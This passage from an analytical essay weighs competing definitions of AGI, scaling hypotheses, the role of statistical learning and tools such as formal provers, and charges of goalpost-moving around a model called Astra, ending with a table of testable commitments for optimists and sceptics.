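Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition. He requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities and accepts that people are watering the term down, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* reports that OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

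Under Hassabis's definition, a proponent has to show that the system can do every cognitive task people can do, so a sceptic needs to find only one that it can't. Under Chen and his colleagues' definition, one failure proves very little, because every person fails at something too. The sceptic then has to explain why we shouldn't credit a system that knows more than any person with general intelligence, when we readily credit people with it.

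The four academics' comparison with individuals is fair for specialised skills. Nobody can practise medicine, law and structural engineering, so it would be odd to demand all three from a machine before calling it as general as a person. The comparison is less convincing for things that nearly everyone can do. Most adults can learn an unfamiliar job over a few months. The academics object to demands for instant learning because we don't ask that of people, but we do expect people to learn given time. Judging machines by what nearly every adult can do would hold them to no higher standard than people, and a sceptic could still refute a claim of general intelligence by finding one common ability that the machine lacked.

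*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", though the two can differ. A typical ten-year-old has general intelligence, but a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities would not outperform people at most paid work. Someone could accept the essay's conclusion about general intelligence and still deny that OpenAI has built what OpenAI calls AGI.

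### General at what level

Generality and skill are separate. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the term, thinks today's models still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet.

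Psychologists use "general" in yet another sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the scores have in common "general intelligence". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in people, so in this sense the models already have general intelligence.

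But the figure doesn't measure how able the models are. If a school gave the same tests to pupils aged five to fifteen, one factor would also explain most of the variation, because the older pupils would do better at everything. Krakauer acknowledges that the steady improvement of later models has a similar effect. One factor also explained less of the variation, 64 per cent, among models released after September 2024, though he had only four of them and used four benchmarks.

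In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of testing for intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. A sceptic could no longer dismiss a good result by saying the machine lacked "real" intelligence, but a proponent would have to say which tasks count and how much.

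They also propose a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes cluster in difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 32 times as high as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. A high score would be evidence of AGI only if the model could also do hard tasks.

### Marcus on Astra

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's success on ARC-AGI was "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI. He suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, but called his opinion very tentative. After Huang's announcement, he went further and said that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

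Marcus can support his claim that a score is not proof just by pointing out what the test leaves out, but to support his claim that Astra falls short, he needs to name something it can't do. He offers ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, and says that, as far as he knows, no AI has succeeded at any of them. This is weaker than evidence that Astra tried them and failed. Marcus complains that enthusiasts got to use Astra before its release and sceptics did not, so it would have been hard for him to provide better evidence that day.

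The bet is older than the definition of AGI he helped develop, so Forrester's charge that he switched standards is only partly fair. He did not invent a harder test after seeing what Astra could do, but he should say which of his two standards decides the question.

### What counts as statistical learning

Today's systems do much more than predict the next word. Reinforcement learning is plainly statistical learning, but other additions are harder to classify. A system may search many possible answers, run a calculator or a web browser, or send its work to a formal prover, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic that people wrote by hand.

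Imagine a model that writes a correct proof once in every hundred attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

and the prover can pick it out. Without the prover, a mathematician would have 500 proofs, about five of them correct, and would have to find those five herself. A sceptic can say that the hand-written rules turned a poor guesser into a reliable mathematician. A proponent can answer that the learned part came up with the proof, and that the prover on its own would have had nothing to check.

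Both are right, because the system needs both the learned model and the prover, and the result can't be divided into a share due to each. It is more useful to ask what people would have to build for the next task. If the same prover works for any theorem, it is a general tool, like a mathematician's pen and paper. If engineers need to write a new program for every kind of problem, much of the generality comes from them.

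Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games allow the same two readings. In one game Astra kept a compact record of the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out which control did what. A sceptic can attribute the results to the symbols, as Marcus does, and also to OpenAI's own harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that other developers can't use that harness.

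A proponent can reply that the model learned to write such notes in training, so they don't count as an addition to statistical learning.

Knowing whether OpenAI's engineers designed the notation, or built a separate component to handle it, would help decide between these readings. Marcus says outsiders know little about how Astra works. OpenAI does know, so it should publish the details if it wants statistical learning to get the credit.

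Both sides can also define their terms so that their claims can hardly be wrong. If any program with one fitted number counts as statistical learning, then so does a thousand pages of hand-written rules with one fitted threshold, and almost any future AI would prove the optimist right. On the sceptical side, one reader of Astral Codex Ten thinks that language models are intrinsically limited but that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". That may be a reasonable use of the word, but a sceptic who reclassifies every successful system this way can keep his claim true even when it no longer applies to any system being built.

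The difference matters most for people who expect AGI to need a new approach. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay whose author expects this, discusses the objection that the new approach "would just be another variety of ML" (machine learning). If the objection is right, statistical learning could still lead to AGI even if today's language models are a dead end.

### Two versions of the scaling hypothesis

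"Scaling works" also has more than one meaning. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error follows a scaling law as computing power increases. They cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the computing power would cut the error by 15 to 55 per cent. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls.

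They argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable. It would be false if the error stopped falling as computing power grew. But it is of little interest on its own, since people care about scaling mainly because of what larger models might be able to do. The strong hypothesis doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when, so no result can contradict it. If an ability fails to appear, supporters of the hypothesis can always say the model was too small.

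A new ability may also seem sudden because of how researchers score answers. If a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently, raising its accuracy on single digits from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 per cent raises the share of fully correct answers from 3 to 17, 59 and 95 per cent. Counting only fully correct answers makes steady progress on single digits look like the almost sudden appearance of an ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore want researchers to use several measures and to register their predictions before they train a larger model.

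Their criticism is fair, but part of the problem is how the claim is worded. No number of failures can refute "some larger model will have this ability" or prove "no model will ever have it", but adding a limit on computing power makes both claims testable. For example, the claim that a model with a thousand times today's computing power will be able to run a small business for a year could turn out to be false, and so could its denial.

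Unpredictability should also make critics cautious. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear in a larger model, critics can't be sure that a particular one will stay missing.

### What most researchers doubted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Seventy-six per cent of the respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

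The survey question covered only current approaches, though critics often cite the result as expert opinion against AGI. It leaves open whether new kinds of statistical learning could succeed and how long they would take to find. LeCun, for instance, thinks that the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so he could answer "very unlikely" without believing in any barrier to statistical learning. "Current approaches" also meant something different in early 2025, before developers had expanded reinforcement learning as far as they have now. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers did not believe scale alone would be enough, but it doesn't support a claim about a permanent barrier, because respondents weren't asked about one.

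Many people also assume that if AGI needs a new approach, it must be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long something will last when all we know is how long it has lasted already. If the wait for the next big advance has gone on for *a* years, the chance that it will go on for at least *t* more is

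*a* / (*a* + *t*)

This equals one half when *t* = *a* and three quarters when *t* = *a*/3. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives an even chance of an advance as big as that within sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five.

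The result depends heavily on how big an advance AGI needs. Alexander lists the multi-layer network as a discovery of 1967. If AGI needs something as fundamental as that, the same rule gives an even chance only after another 59 years. He thinks AGI is unlikely to need an advance that fundamental, because the brain is itself a neural network.

His figures also give the chance of an advance of a certain size, which may not be the advance AGI needs. If only one in three such advances would lead to AGI, the 25 per cent chance within three years falls to about 8 per cent, before allowing time for development. Alexander expects development to be quick, because companies already have the computing power a new method would need. They also have little reason to look hard for a new method until scaling stops working, so the search could speed up then.

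The argument is too rough to support a date, but it does require anyone who moves from "language models will not be enough" to "AGI is decades away" to explain why the missing idea will take so long to find. One of Alexander's readers goes further and puts the "meta burden of proof" on sceptics to show why progress should stop with today's systems. This demand is fair if the sceptics claim that progress will stop, but not if they only doubt that it will reach AGI.

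### Revising a standard or moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit the latest result, and both have a point. HotNews reports that in 2023 Huang described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well. In March 2026 an interviewer asked him about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, and he answered that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). NDTV points out that this test did not require the company to survive. In September he again said that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. On the other side, Musser writes that after every advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary to keep people and machines apart.

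People sometimes have good reasons to change a standard. After Deep Blue, it made sense to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But anyone who had proposed that test should have admitted that Deep Blue had passed it and that they had been wrong about what chess required. The reason for changing a standard should also apply whichever side benefits. A critic who now calls short typed conversations too easy a test can't use a model's failure in one as evidence that it lacks intelligence.

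Moving the goalposts means changing the standard just enough to protect an old conclusion. Each side can best prevent this by committing to a standard before the next result.

| Term | What someone who expects AGI should fix | What someone who claims a barrier should fix |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI** | Where the tasks come from, what score is enough, and whether to compare the system with a typical person or with the best in each field | A kind of task that most people can do and no such system ever will |
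| **Statistical learning** | Which parts engineers may write by hand, and which tools the system may use | The feature of learning systems that causes the barrier, so that others can tell whether a new method has it |
| **Scaling** | Which abilities will appear, with how much computing power and by when | Which abilities will still be missing at that point |

An optimist might predict that by the end of 2030, a trained system will learn at least 18 of 20 randomly chosen office jobs within three months, as well as a typical new employee would, using only software that any office can buy. A sceptic might predict that it will learn no more than five. If it learned twelve, both would be wrong. If it learned three, the optimist would be wrong, but the sceptic would still have to argue separately that no later system could do better.
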